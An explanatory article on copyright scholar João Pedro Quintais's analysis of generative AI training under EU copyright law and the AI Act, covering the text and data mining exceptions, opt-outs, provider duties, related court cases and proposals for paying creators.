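# João Pedro Quintais on generative AI, copyright and the EU AI Act

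## Who Quintais is and the EU rules he writes about

João Pedro Quintais is a copyright scholar and associate professor at the Institute for Information Law (IViR) of the University of Amsterdam. He studies how European Union copyright law applies to new technology. Since 2023, much of his writing has dealt with generative AI, which is software such as ChatGPT or Midjourney that is trained on very large collections of existing material to produce text, images or music. Copyright protects much of that material, and training usually involves copying it. Quintais examines when EU law allows this copying and what the EU's AI Act of 2024 adds to the rules. He also studies how users' freedom of expression is affected when companies filter what people generate and post.

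### From file-sharing to generative AI

Quintais's first large subject was "alternative compensation systems", a family of proposals that scholars and policymakers developed in the early 2000s in response to illegal file-sharing. Under such a scheme, individuals may download, upload, share or modify works online without asking each right holder. Right holders can no longer forbid these uses, but they or the creators receive a payment in return. Quintais wrote his doctoral thesis on these systems. The university's register of doctorates (entry *J.P. Quintais, 1982*) gives 12 January 2017 as the date of his degree, P. Bernt Hugenholtz as supervisor and L. Guibault as assistant supervisor. The thesis came out as a book the same year. According to IViR's abstract of it, he favours "remunerated access over exclusivity and enforcement" for large-scale online use by individuals.

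He then turned to how online platforms enforce copyright. He led the work on content moderation (the rules and software platforms use to remove or restrict what users post) in reCreating Europe, an EU-funded research project. Quintais, Mezei and colleagues traced how platforms' own copyright rules had developed. They found that the rules had become more complex and harder to understand. They also found that control had shifted towards the platforms, which benefited platforms and large right holders at the expense of ordinary users and creators. Neither finding was equally true of every platform. In *Using Terms and Conditions to apply Fundamental Rights to Content Moderation*, Quintais, Appelman and Ó Fathaigh described platforms' moderation systems as "fundamentally broken".

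In April 2023 Quintais and Nick Diakopoulos published a primer on copyright and generative AI for news media. On 9 May, two days before an expected vote in the European Parliament, he examined a leaked version of the Parliament's draft of the AI Act in a Kluwer Copyright Blog post, *Generative AI, Copyright and the AI Act* (Quintais, 2023). The draft would have required providers of generative models to publish a summary of the copyright-protected training data they used. He argued that nobody could comply if this meant an itemised list of works and their owners. The threshold for protection is low, so almost any text or picture may qualify. Authors need not register their works, ownership can differ between countries, and ownership data are poor. He suggested requiring best efforts instead. The final Act requires a summary of training content in general, whether protected or not, which avoids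 the worst of the problem he identified.

In January 2025, Quintais published a full journal article with the same title as the post. *Generative AI, Copyright and the AI Act* (Quintais, 2025) examines the final text of the Act and its tensions with copyright law. He mostly interprets the existing rules and identifies their gaps, and he expressly does not propose a reform of his own. The article also returns to the subject of his thesis by discussing other scholars' proposals for statutory licences and levies to pay authors for AI's use of their work. He treats these proposals as successors to the file-sharing schemes, but finds serious obstacles in each.

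His later work still deals with the AI Act and court cases. He and Michael Veale wrote *The Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, a chapter for a commentary on the Act. In November 2026, IViR added his first reflections on an Advocate General's opinion in *Like Company* to *Quintais, J*, its running list of his publications. The case is a Hungarian dispute with Google over chatbots and copyright that is before the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU).

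His main project is now a study of how EU law governs the moderation of AI-generated content. It runs from April 2026 to March 2031 and is funded by a Vidi grant from the Dutch Research Council (NWO), worth at most €850,000 according to IViR. In a 2025 interview with the University of Amsterdam, he said that legislators had not properly foreseen ChatGPT, which spread while they were still debating the AI Act. He also said that the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 regulation on online intermediaries, falls short on AI models built into platforms. He plans to combine legal analysis with empirical study of whether AI providers do what they promise, because without it they might get away with "a compliance theatre". He welcomes the current push to simplify EU digital rules if it brings clarity, but opposes it if it only means deregulation.

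### Roles and funding

Several of his positions relate to the subjects he writes about. He is one of four managing editors of the Kluwer Copyright Blog, according to its *About Us* page. The blog published his 2023 post, and his 2025 article repeatedly cites other contributions to it. His IViR staff page, *Dr. J.P. Quintais*, also lists him as a member of the European Copyright Society, a group of scholars that has published its own comment on *Like Company*. He co-chairs the academic advisory board of Article 21, a private body certified under the DSA to settle disputes between users and platforms out of court, and has published on this kind of dispute settlement. He also leads the legal research in CommonsDB, an EU-funded project on a public content repository that includes AI training data.

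Quintais is a senior fellow at the Lisbon Council, a Brussels think tank. In June 2025 it published his policy brief *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality* (Quintais, 2025), on whether EU copyright rules bind companies that train their AI models abroad. The funding readers should weigh most carefully is the support the Council received for this project from Meta and Google, which both develop AI models. A footnote on the first page discloses this support and states that he worked in academic independence and under the Dutch code of conduct for research integrity.

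In the brief, Quintais argues that EU copyright law does not govern training outside the EU, a conclusion that suits the sponsors. But he had made the same argument five months earlier in the journal article, which declares no competing interests, so the brief is weak evidence that the money shaped his view. Both texts say that the present rules are unlikely to secure fair pay for creators, but they differ in emphasis. The article closes mainly on how to pay creators, while the last sentence of the brief is about legal certainty, easier compliance and promoting AI development in Europe.

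### The two exceptions for text and data mining

Copyright gives an author the exclusive right to reproduce a work, so a developer who copies protected texts or pictures to train a model needs either permission or a legal exception. The most important EU exceptions are in the Directive on Copyright in the Digital Single Market (CDSM Directive, *Directive (EU) 2019/790 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2019). They cover text and data mining (TDM), which the directive defines as any automated technique for analysing digital text and data to generate information, such as patterns, trends and correlations. The definition predates ChatGPT. Most scholars, including Quintais, think it largely covers AI training, though some dispute this.

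Article 3 is for science and Article 4 is for everyone. The differences follow from that, as a comparison drawn largely from Quintais shows.

| | Article 3 | Article 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Who benefits | Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions | Anyone, including companies |
| Purpose | Scientific research | Any TDM |
| Lawful access to the work | Required | Required |
| Can the right holder opt out? | No | Yes |
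| Can a contract exclude the exception? | No | Yes |
| Keeping the copies | For research, with appropriate security | As long as the TDM requires |

Under Article 4(3) of the directive, the general exception applies only if right holders have not opted out by expressly reserving the use of their works "in an appropriate manner". For content that is publicly available online, the directive gives "machine-readable means" as an example. Recital 18 mentions metadata and a website's terms and conditions. (A recital is an explanatory paragraph before the articles of an EU law; it guides interpretation but does not itself create duties.) What counts as machine-readable in practice is disputed.

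If a photographer publishes a picture on a website with a valid opt-out, a company needs a licence to mine it for a commercial model. A university laboratory with lawful access to the picture may still mine it for research, because an opt-out has no effect on Article 3. Without the opt-out, the company could mine the picture too, and Kluwer Copyright Blog's *The New Copyright Directive* stresses that the company's commercial motive would make no difference.

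Both exceptions cover only copying and extraction, so a developer who has lawfully copied a million photographs for TDM may not publish them as a dataset. Because these rules are in a directive, each of the 27 member states has to write them into its own law, and Quintais rates the variations between national versions as slight to moderate.

### The two copyright duties in the AI Act

The AI Act is a regulation, so it applies directly in every member state. It has 113 articles, 180 recitals and 13 annexes, but only a small part concerns copyright. Article 53(1) lists the duties of providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which can perform many distinct tasks. Large language models are an example. Two of these duties, in force since 2 August 2025, are relevant to copyright.

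- Under Article 53(1)(c), the copyright policy duty, the provider must have a policy for complying with EU law on copyright and related rights. In particular, the policy must serve to identify and comply with opt-outs under Article 4(3) of the CDSM Directive, "including through state-of-the-art technologies".
- Under Article 53(1)(d), the provider must draw up and publish "a sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training". This is the training-content summary, for which the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, supplies a template.

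This is still the wording in the European Commission's *Article 53*, a consolidated text of 27 July 2026 that includes the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the Act. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's paperwork, unless their models pose systemic risks, but both of these duties still apply to them. The Act does not apply to models used only for scientific research.

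The copyright policy duty refers to the opt-out by article number, which ties the Act to the directive. The training-content summary is less directly connected. Right holders who have opted out can hardly tell whether a developer respected their choice without some idea of where the training data came from and when the developer collected them. Quintais expects the summary to help with this and to give clues about whether the copying took place in the EU and whether the developer had lawful access. He notes that it should also serve other interests, such as privacy and research into bias.

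### Dataset makers, model providers and system providers

Both duties apply to the provider of a model. Several other parties are usually involved in an AI product, and much of Quintais's criticism of the Act depends on who they are.

LAION is a German non-profit that makes datasets, the best known of which pair images with descriptions. These consist mostly of links to pictures elsewhere on the web. Commercial developers have used them, including the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. LAION carries out TDM to prepare such a dataset, so the CDSM Directive governs that work. The AI Act's copyright duties do not apply to LAION unless it also places a model on the market.

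OpenAI is a model provider because it develops the GPT models and puts them on the market. It is also a system provider because it makes ChatGPT. Under the Act, an AI system is a product that combines a model with further components, such as a user interface. Quintais compares the model to an engine and the system to a car. A company that makes both still has its duties for the model after building it into the system. A company that builds a chatbot on another company's model is in principle free of the duties in Article 53(1). The copyright scholar Alexander Peukert reasons that compliance requires access to and control over the model, which only the model provider has, and Quintais agrees.

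Copyright problems arise at both ends of this chain, but the Act's duties apply in the middle. Upstream, a Hamburg court held in 2024 that LAION could rely on the research exception, under which opt-outs do not count. If a commercial developer then trains on the resulting dataset, it must respect opt-outs, but Quintais finds it difficult to see how it could do so effectively for material that someone else gathered. Downstream, an infringing picture usually appears only when a user types a request into a finished system. If the system's maker did not also make the model, it is unclear who should prevent this under the Act.

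### Public law and private law

Quintais writes that the AI Act "does not mix well with copyright law" because the two are different kinds of law, and most of his analysis of the Act follows from this difference. The Act is public law and resembles product-safety law. The state sets requirements for a product in the general interest, an authority supervises the companies that sell it, and the penalty for a breach is a fine. Copyright is mostly private law. It gives a person a right over a specific work, and that person decides whether to license the work, sue over it or do nothing. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights protects this right as property.

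If a developer trains a model inside the EU and ignores a photographer's valid opt-out, the photographer can sue under copyright law because the general text and data mining exception no longer covers the copying. Under the AI Act, the photographer can only complain to the AI Office, which may look into the provider's overall policy but is not responsible for checking individual works. A provider with no copyright policy breaches the Act even if it has licensed every work it used, although that breach alone does not infringe anyone's copyright.

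Product-safety law and copyright law also conflict over where they apply. Product-safety law covers goods on the EU market, wherever they were made. Under copyright's principle of territoriality, each country's law governs only acts that take place there. If a company trains a model in Japan and sells it in Europe, European standards would apply under the product-safety approach and Japanese law under the copyright approach. Recital 106 of the Act follows the product-safety approach, but Quintais disputes that a recital can have this effect.

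The Act gives only partial guidance on how it relates to copyright law. Under recitals 108 and 109, it does not affect copyright law or its enforcement. Yet Article 2, which lists the areas of law that the Act does not affect, includes the liability of online intermediaries but not copyright. Peukert calls the copyright provisions "a fusion of two different types of laws", and Quintais himself concedes that the Act and copyright law are not completely separate. If a provider's web crawler ignored an opt-out format specified in the Code of Practice (a voluntary code that providers can use to show that they meet their duties), a national court might treat this as proof that the provider had disregarded a valid reservation under Article 4(3). The provider would then lose the exception, and its regulatory failure would become copyright infringement.

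## Whether AI training is lawful and how creators should be paid

What creators can earn from AI training depends on the scope of the general exception in Article 4 of the CDSM Directive and on what right holders must do to opt out of it.

### Does training count as text and data mining?

In his 2025 article, Quintais sets out the range of scholarly views. Giuseppe Abbamonte concludes that TDM covers all the copying involved in building a model. Eleonora Rosati argues that the AI Act does not establish this. In her view, some later copying, such as when someone searches a dataset and retrieves pictures from it, may fall outside the TDM exception. Tim Dornis argues in *The Training of Generative AI Is Not Text and Data Mining* that mining extracts information about works, whereas generative training exploits the authors' expression.

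Quintais's view is closest to Abbamonte's. He cites the directive's broad definition of TDM, which lists patterns and correlations as examples of what mining finds. Training a language model consists largely of finding such regularities. He also cites recital 105 of the AI Act, which describes TDM as a technique for developing generative models and refers to the opt-out. He considers it "mostly settled" that the definition covers training in a broad sense, but leaves open whether it covers every copy a developer makes in the process.

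Recital 105 is partly bad news for developers. Some lawyers had argued that developers need no copyright exception, because a machine that merely analyses a work does not use it in a way that concerns copyright. Under the recital, mining protected content requires permission unless an exception applies. Quintais calls this "another nail in the coffin" of that argument.

A recital from 2024, though, is rather weak evidence about the 2019 definition. It shows only how the legislature later understood its own directive. The opt-out duty in Article 53(1)(c) of the Act is better evidence, because it is binding and would have little point if training were not TDM. It is still not conclusive, since on Dornis's reading the duty could apply to collecting and filtering data before training starts.

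GEMA, Germany's collective management organisation (CMO) for music, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs, which ChatGPT reproduced in response to simple requests. A CMO licenses the works of many right holders and distributes the income. In *GEMA v OpenAI*, decided on 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court accepted that compiling training data can be TDM. But it held that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics and so contained copies of them, and that the exception did not cover those copies. The ruling fits Quintais's position better than Abbamonte's or Dornis's, because it leaves the exception available for training but not for everything that training produces.

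Whether a model contains copies is disputed. Guadamuz (2026), in *An end to the input-output dichotomy in AI copyright*, argues that training yields a different product, which "does not contain any copies as such". That claim is hard to defend for lyrics that a user can get back almost word for word, though it may be true of most training material.

### *Like Company v Google*

The CJEU could settle these questions for all member states, and *Like Company v Google* (C-250/25) is its first case on generative AI. Like Company runs Hungarian news websites. According to the law firm REVERA, a user asked Google's chatbot to summarise a Like Company article about a singer's plan to release dolphins into Lake Balaton, and the chatbot gave a detailed answer. The publisher alleges that Google used its articles to train models and reproduced the articles in answers. It relies on Article 15 of the CDSM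 Directive, which gives press publishers a special right over the online use of their publications. A Budapest court referred four questions to the CJEU in April 2025, two about training and two about the chatbot's answers.

*Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* (2026) urged the judges to be cautious. The university's record lists Péter Mezei, Martin Kretschmer, Thomas Margoni and Alexander Peukert as the comment's authors. IViR also lists it among Quintais's publications, but it is safer to read it as the view of the European Copyright Society, whose opinions represent a majority of its members, than as his own view on every point.

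Mezei and colleagues mainly object that the Hungarian court's questions are confused. The questions do not clearly distinguish a chatbot from a language model or a search engine, training from the display of answers, or the press publishers' right from authors' rights. A broad ruling based on these questions could affect every developer in Europe. Mezei and colleagues fear a "licensing economy" in which non-European multinationals offer AI as a service, while creators still have no say and no fair share of the revenue. They advised the judges to focus on the chatbot's answers.

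Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, whose role is to propose a solution before the judges decide, took a similar approach. In the *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), delivered on 3 November, he advised the CJEU to reject both questions about training as hypothetical because there was no evidence that Google had trained on Like Company's articles. He added that the publisher's special right would not cover training anyway, because training is not an "online use" of a press publication.

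Szpunar nevertheless gave his view on training, which largely agrees with Quintais's. He considers that training involves copying that matters for copyright, but that the TDM exception generally permits it. He also checked this result against the three-step test, which limits copyright exceptions to special cases that do not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably harm the right holder. He found that the test did not require a narrower reading of the TDM exception. This is the most authoritative support so far for treating training as TDM, but he warned that some of his views on the hypothetical questions are provisional. If the judges agree that the questions are inadmissible, they need not address training, and the dispute will stay open until another case arrives.

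He saw more room for infringement in the chatbot's answers. Gemini can retrieve web pages in real time and base its answers on them, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the opinion, lists two circumstances that matter for the publisher's reproduction right. One is unlawful access, for example by getting round a paywall. The other is an answer that reuses the article's wording so recognisably that the user no longer needs to read the original. Anyone may report facts, so Google could tell its users about the dolphins, but not in wording close to the journalist's. The provider is responsible if such reuse is inherent in its business model or if the provider has not taken credible and effective measures to prevent it.

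Before he treated training and answers separately, Szpunar had suggested at the hearing in March 2026 that a court might have to consider the whole chain of actions leading to an infringement. Guadamuz objected that this would let courts treat any use of a model as an extension of its training, even if the answer reproduced nothing protected. The CJEU had not given judgment by late November, according to Digital Policy Alert's timeline.

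### What makes an opt-out valid

If training is TDM, a right holder who wants to be paid must first opt out. Under Article 4(3) of the directive, machine-readable means are only one example of an "appropriate" reservation. Recital 18 is stricter for content publicly available online, where only machine-readable means are appropriate, although these may include a website's terms and conditions. Quintais concludes that such terms count only if a machine can read them as a reservation, which would require a suitable format, metadata, clear wording and information about the rights. In his view, a sentence of ordinary prose on a page of legal terms is not enough.

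He is equally dismissive of most of the public declarations by which CMOs such as SACEM in France and Sabam in Belgium, and companies such as Sony Music, have tried to opt out. He thinks they may be useful as political signals but are not "appropriate" in the legal sense. They are also impractical, because a crawler can copy song lyrics from a fan site without ever visiting the website of a Belgian CMO.

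The Hamburg Regional Court was more open to opt-outs written in natural language in *Kneschke v LAION* (2024). The photographer Robert Kneschke had sued because LAION copied one of his pictures while preparing its dataset. The court decided the case under the research exception, so it did not have to rule on the opt-out, but it said it would probably accept one in natural language. It reasoned that companies able to build software that understands text can also use such software to find opt-outs.

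A month later, the Amsterdam District Court reached the opposite conclusion in *DPG Media v HowardsHome*, a dispute over a news service that automatically reused publishers' feeds. According to Mondaq's *AI and the Redefinition of Law in Code*, the judges treated recital 18 as binding and held that an opt-out for online content must be machine-readable. The outcome supports Quintais, but the reasoning is open to challenge because recitals are not binding. He needs the more modest claim that recital 18 explains what the word "appropriate" in the article means. That claim also lets him rely on recital 18 while rejecting recital 106 of the AI Act, which in his view adds a rule that the Act's articles do not contain.

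The appeal in *Kneschke v LAION* partly supported Quintais's position. On 10 December 2025, the Hamburg Higher Regional Court again dismissed the photographer's claim and found that the plain-language reservation was not machine-readable by the technical standards of 2021, when LAION made the copy. That finding undercuts the lower court's remark. But because the test depends on the technology available at the time of copying, the result could be different for a copy made in 2026.

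Szpunar appears to favour such a test. According to *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen 2026), an AI-assisted report in the German trade press, he accepts robots.txt, a file with instructions for crawlers, as a common means of opting out. He would also accept terms of use if current crawlers reliably understand them. On that view, whether a reservation is "machine-readable" depends on what machines can understand, whereas Quintais looks at its form. Quintais's reading is more predictable for developers, since a crawler can check a standard signal on millions of sites, while two language models might interpret the same vague clause differently. It is harder on an illustrator who knows how to write "no AI training" but not how to edit metadata. An agreed technical standard would remove most of the problem, and the AI Act encourages one. Quintais expects it to involve some kind of public registry.

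Even a standard opt-out signal can leave some copies or uses unprotected. Quintais asks whether an opt-out attaches to the work or to each digital copy of it. If it attaches only to the copy, a photographer who opts out on her own website has no protection when someone reposts the picture elsewhere. Existing tools can also block less than they appear to. Site owners can add Google-Extended to robots.txt to refuse the use of their pages for training Gemini and for answers in Gemini's apps. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Google-Extended*, points out that it does not block AI Overviews or AI Mode, which are part of Google's search engine.

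Even if nobody has opted out, the developer needs lawful access to the work. Cornelißen reports that Szpunar would rule out obviously illegal sources, such as pirate sites, and the circumvention of technical protection. It is less clear whether a website's terms alone can make access unlawful. If they can, a plain-language ban that fails as an opt-out might still prevent the developer from relying on the exception. In July 2026, the European Copyright Society issued a separate opinion on lawful access, which IViR also lists among Quintais's publications.

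### Who would receive the money

Supporters of the opt-out hope that it will give right holders bargaining power and lead to licences. In *The Battle for Data*, a Meta-funded policy brief, Biga (2026) defends the opt-out as a workable compromise as long as reservations follow a standard. He acknowledges that no rule can maximise both access to data and right holders' income.

A more basic problem, according to Quintais, is that only the owner of the reproduction right can opt out and sell a licence, and many creators have transferred that right to a publisher or producer. If a novelist has signed over all her rights, the publisher can license the novel for training and keep any income the contract does not require it to share. Katharine Trendacosta and Cory Doctorow expect dominant companies to require creators to surrender "training rights" as a standard condition of working with them. Quintais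 finds this criticism at least partly accurate. OpenAI had by then made deals with Axel Springer, the Financial Times and Le Monde, among others, but he found no evidence that such deals raised individual creators' pay.

Large publishers may not have a strong bargaining position either. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, objects that Szpunar's opinion depends on publishers' ability to bargain with Google, and that no competition authority has found that they have it. If he is right, a freelance illustrator can expect even less from individual negotiation.

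Articles 18 to 23 of the CDSM Directive entitle authors and performers to appropriate and proportionate remuneration when they transfer their rights, and in some cases to an adjustment of the contract. Quintais doubts that these rules fit AI training well and turns to collective solutions.

### Collective licensing and collective bargaining

CMOs seem the natural candidates to license training, but Quintais identifies five obstacles:

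- Most CMOs operate in one country. They can license only copying that takes place there, or elsewhere through partner organisations.
- It is unclear whether CMOs hold the necessary rights. Their agreements with members may not cover training, or the members may already have transferred the rights to publishers or producers.
- The quantities are enormous. GPT-3, a model from 2020 that he already calls outdated, was trained on about 570 GB of filtered text, and its dataset contained some 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Most CMOs' repertoires are a drop in that ocean, so identifying works and distributing payments could cost more than the licence earns.
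- CMOs usually license their whole repertoire at once, but would have to take account of opt-outs for each item in it.
- EU law does not make collective management of training rights compulsory, so a CMO normally represents only its members. Article 12 of the directive lets member states extend a licence to non-members, but only under strict conditions. In January 2025, he knew of no CMO in the EU that met them for AI training.

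His strict view of opt-outs adds a difficulty that he does not list. If a CMO's public declaration has no legal effect, developers can train on the works for free and don't need to buy a licence from the CMO.

The argument from quantity is less decisive than it looks, because a repertoire's share of the training data is a poor measure of its value. The nine songs in *GEMA v OpenAI* made up a minute part of the data, yet they were enough for an infringement ruling against OpenAI. Quintais himself suggests that CMOs could sell datasets of their repertoires with high-quality metadata, which would be more useful than permission.

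He is more hopeful about collective bargaining, in which a union or similar body negotiates terms for a whole group of creators. US performers' and authors' unions have used it with some success to limit the use of AI. One agreement can cover training, output and AI tools in the workplace, whereas a training licence covers only the input. In the EU, the directive's recitals name collective bargaining as a way to achieve fair remuneration, and the European Commission accepts in its competition guidelines that some self-employed creators may bargain together.

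This could help creators who have transferred their rights, because the union negotiates with the publisher or producer who now holds those rights. It does much less for people who have no publisher or producer, such as an amateur photographer whose pictures a crawler finds online. Quintais treats it as a promising subject for research rather than a finished plan.

### A statutory licence or a levy

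Christophe Geiger and Vincenzo Iaia propose abolishing the opt-out for commercial text and data mining. Developers could mine any work they can lawfully access, but the law would require them to pay. As Quintais describes the plan, either a supervisory authority would determine the payment under mandatory collective management, or legislators would set criteria for calculating it. The plan is attractive because nobody would have to find and negotiate with millions of right holders. Creators who lack the technical skill to opt out would still be paid, and developers would no longer risk training on a work because they missed its opt-out.

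Quintais doubts that the EU would repeal an opt-out it adopted only in 2019 and create a new supervisory body to replace it. He also asks whether the maker of the dataset, the model provider, the provider of the finished system or all of them would owe the money. The plan would need rules on which country's law applies and how to divide the income between member states. These gaps are serious, but legislators could fill them, so they do not show that the idea is unsound.

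Martin Senftleben proposes a levy on output instead. Providers of AI systems whose products can replace human literary and artistic work would pay a percentage of their revenue, and collective management organisations would spend the money on support, training and new creative opportunities for authors. The levy addresses the harm that creators fear most, losing commissions to machines, and courts would not have to trace particular outputs to particular works. It might also reach companies that trained their models abroad.

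Quintais objects that most AI output does not copy a protected work, so the levy would have no link to the use of copyright works and would really be a tax. CJEU case law on private copying levies requires such a link, though it allows rough estimates. He also asks how anyone could set a fair rate without identifying the harm. Finally, he argues that because copyright protects expression but not ideas or styles, charging for machine-made imitations of style would extend something like copyright to material that nobody owns.

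Senftleben answers that the systems learned from protected works in the first place. Quintais replies that this confuses two legal regimes, because the law already treats training and output separately. That is a fair description of present law, but Senftleben is proposing to change the law, and a legislature may choose to tax one industry to support another. The stronger objection is that the rate would be hard to set, which would remain true even if everyone agreed to call the levy a tax. Quintais still urges lawmakers to consider both plans closely.

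Quintais published a text titled *Alternative Compensation Systems* in August 2026, according to IViR. In the wider debate about reform, Mondaq's *European Parliament's New Study on Generative AI and Copyright Calls for Overhaul* reports on a study for the Parliament that recommends changing the opt-out regime.

A Belgian case unrelated to AI may matter more for creators who have sold their rights. Under Belgian law, authors and performers who transfer their exclusive rights keep a claim to payment from streaming services and content-sharing platforms. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation* (2026), Szpunar advised on 19 November that EU law does not in principle forbid separating the right to authorise a use from the right to be paid for it. However, he found some of the detailed rules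 for authors and performers unlawful. If the judges agree with him on the principle, a legislator could consider giving creators a similar claim to payment for AI training, which publishers could not acquire by contract. The claim would also have to cover works without an opt-out, because the present exception lets developers mine those without paying.

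## What the AI Act demands of model providers and how far it reaches

### How much the copyright policy duty requires

Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act requires model providers to have a copyright policy but does not specify how well it has to work. In his 2025 article, Quintais considers three readings: the provider might have to achieve a result, make an effort, or only write a document. He thinks the duty is at most one of effort. He would find it unsatisfactory if a document were enough, partly because recital 106 refers to actual compliance with opt-outs.

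Suppose a provider programs its crawler to obey opt-outs, but a software fault makes it ignore some of them for a week. If the Act requires a result, the provider has breached it. If the Act requires effort, the provider has probably complied as long as it tested the crawler and fixed the fault. If the Act requires only a document, the provider would have complied even without testing the crawler. The second reading fits the article best, because a provider can hardly "identify and comply with" opt-outs through state-of-the-art technology just by writing a document.

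Whatever standard applies should be proportionate to the provider's size. A company that fine-tunes an existing model (trains it further for its own purposes) is responsible only for that modification.

Quintais is more troubled that the duty does not cover organisations such as LAION, which makes datasets, and Common Crawl, which copies web pages in bulk. Any opt-out technology that model providers adopt to satisfy the Act will therefore not bind these organisations, which often visit the websites first. In *The Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, Michael Veale and Quintais identify further potential loopholes for non-commercial models, open-source models and fine-tuning.

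### The case for applying EU rules to training abroad

Under Recital 106, providers should comply with the copyright policy duty "regardless of the jurisdiction" in which the copying for training takes place. The stated aim is to prevent any provider from gaining an advantage on the EU market by applying lower copyright standards than the EU's. Without such a rule, a developer training in France would have to skip every website with a valid opt-out, while a competitor could copy the same websites in a country with looser rules and still sell its model in France. Developers would then have a reason to move training out of Europe, and the opt-out would lose much of its value to authors.

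Giuseppe Abbamonte calls the rule a "market entry requirement". He derives it from Article 2(1)(a), which applies the Act to anyone who places a GPAI model on the EU market, wherever they are established. The argument is strong because Article 2 is binding.

Malte Stieper and Michael Denga go further and conclude that the EU's copyright directives thereby bind private companies outside the EU. They appeal to the level playing field and the logic of product safety, and also argue that the provider can prevent the harm most cheaply. They accept that offering a foreign-trained model in Europe does not mean the training copies were made there, so their case depends on the AI Act changing the legal position.

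Eleonora Rosati relies on copyright law itself, including CJEU decisions on where an infringement takes place. She argues that the copying is "functionally" essential to the model, so if people in the EU can use the model, the copying is part of a broader process connected to the EU, and EU law may govern it. Her argument does not depend on recital 106 having legal force.

### Quintais's reply

Quintais responded "Color me skeptical" to Abbamonte, Stieper and Denga in a November 2024 post on the Kluwer Copyright Blog. The post already contained the main argument of the article and the 2025 brief.

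Quintais argues that recital 106 would extend providers' duties beyond what Article 53(1)(c) provides, and that it cannot do so because the CJEU has consistently held that recitals cannot create rights or duties. The article requires a policy to comply with EU copyright law, which has territorial limits. On his reading, a provider that copies works only outside those limits has no EU opt-outs to comply with.

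This is the most vulnerable step. Article 53(1)(c) does not mention where training takes place, and courts use recitals to interpret provisions that leave such questions open. Quintais himself uses recital 106 when he argues that a mere document is not enough. His opponents can reply that the recital only explains how Articles 2 and 53 work together. Rauer, a lawyer quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, thinks the recital's wording clearly suggests that the duty reaches beyond the EU. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) still lists the question as unsettled.

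Quintais next turns to the Rome II Regulation, which determines the applicable law in disputes outside contracts. Under Article 8, copyright infringement falls under the law of the country for which the claimant seeks protection. Because each country's copyright applies only within its territory, a court has to determine where the copying took place. If a developer made all the copies outside the EU, no member state's copyright covers them.

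Finally, Quintais distinguishes training a model from placing it on the market, as the AI Act also does. Text and data mining involves the right to reproduce a work, while offering a finished model is a separate act under different rules. He therefore rejects Rosati's attempt to join the two, writing that "no amount of functional interpretation" can connect them.

This argument is convincing for the copies a developer makes during training, but it does not cover copies that remain inside the model. In *GEMA v OpenAI*, the Munich court held that the models contained the song lyrics. If that is right, someone who installs such a model on a server in Germany may make a new copy there, and German law would apply to that copy wherever the training took place.

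Quintais adds that even if a national law made recital 106 binding, ignoring it would breach the AI Act but not infringe copyright. He finds it odd to punish a provider for failing to comply with EU copyright law when it has respected the copyright law that applied. But a legislature can require foreign producers to meet a standard as a condition of sale, even if that standard did not apply where they made their goods. His argument is therefore much stronger against infringement claims than against a duty under the Act. The dispute over that duty is about whether the binding articles impose it clearly enough.

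A court could settle this by ruling on a fine against a provider that ignored opt-outs abroad, or legislators could move the rule from the recital into an article. *Like Company v Google* may not help, because Szpunar discusses training outside the EU only in the part of his opinion on questions he considers hypothetical. He sees no territorial obstacle to applying the press publishers' right to the chatbot's answers.

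### A model trained in Japan

In the brief, Quintais works through an example from Alexander Peukert. A company trains a model in Japan, does all its TDM there, and then offers the model in the EU. A European right holder sues because the company ignored opt-outs that would have been valid under EU law.

The right holder first needs a court that can hear the case. In *Hejduk*, the CJEU let an Austrian photographer sue in Austria over pictures on a German website because people in Austria could view them, but it limited the claim to damage in Austria. Nobody in Europe can view training copies on a Japanese server, so Quintais considers it uncertain whether a European court would have jurisdiction.

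If a court accepted the case, it would apply Japanese law to the training. Japan's Copyright Act has an exception for uses that do not serve the "enjoyment" of a work, which appears to leave considerable room for AI training. The right holder would probably lose, even if the same copying would have been unlawful in Europe. Under recital 106, the AI Office could still object that the company's policy ignored opt-outs, but Quintais's view would rule out that objection.

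Quintais does not think moving abroad is generally safe. Articles 3 and 4 of the CDSM Directive set fairly clear conditions, whereas US developers depend on fair use, an open-ended exception that courts were testing in more than 30 cases by January 2025.

### Where scraping takes place

Peukert's example assumes that all the copying happens in one known country, but crawlers collect pages from servers worldwide. In the article, Quintais accepts that EU law, including the opt-out, should apply if any of the mining has a clear link to EU territory, and his main example is web scraping. Peukert had proposed applying the copyright policy duty when a provider scrapes websites hosted on servers in the EU. Quintais thought ordinary territoriality would arguably lead to the same result.

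Quintais is much more doubtful in the June 2025 brief. He describes Peukert's proposal as an apparent "localisation fiction" that may prove impractical. Content delivery networks keep copies of a website on servers in many countries, so a crawler that collects a Dutch newspaper might receive it from Frankfurt or Virginia. He also cites *Wintersteiger*, in which the CJEU refused to base jurisdiction on a server of "uncertain location". Even if a court could identify the server, it would still have to decide how much the copying there mattered within the whole operation.

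Quintais has not given up the rule, since the brief still warns developers that some training may have a sufficient link to the EU. But he has made it harder to use, which benefits developers, including the two that funded the project. The new objection also has limits, because *Wintersteiger* concerned which court may hear a case, whereas the question here is which law applies. A developer also normally knows where its own crawlers and storage are. If it saves the copies in Ireland, nobody has to find out which server sent the newspaper. The difficulty arises only when the developer's own machines are outside the EU and the right holder relies on the location of the website.

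### What the training-content summary can show

To prove any of this, a right holder has to rely largely on the training-content summary. Quintais expects it to contain clues about location, lawful access and opt-outs, but not a list of works. Under Recital 107, the summary should list the main data collections and describe other sources in narrative form, but providers may protect trade secrets.

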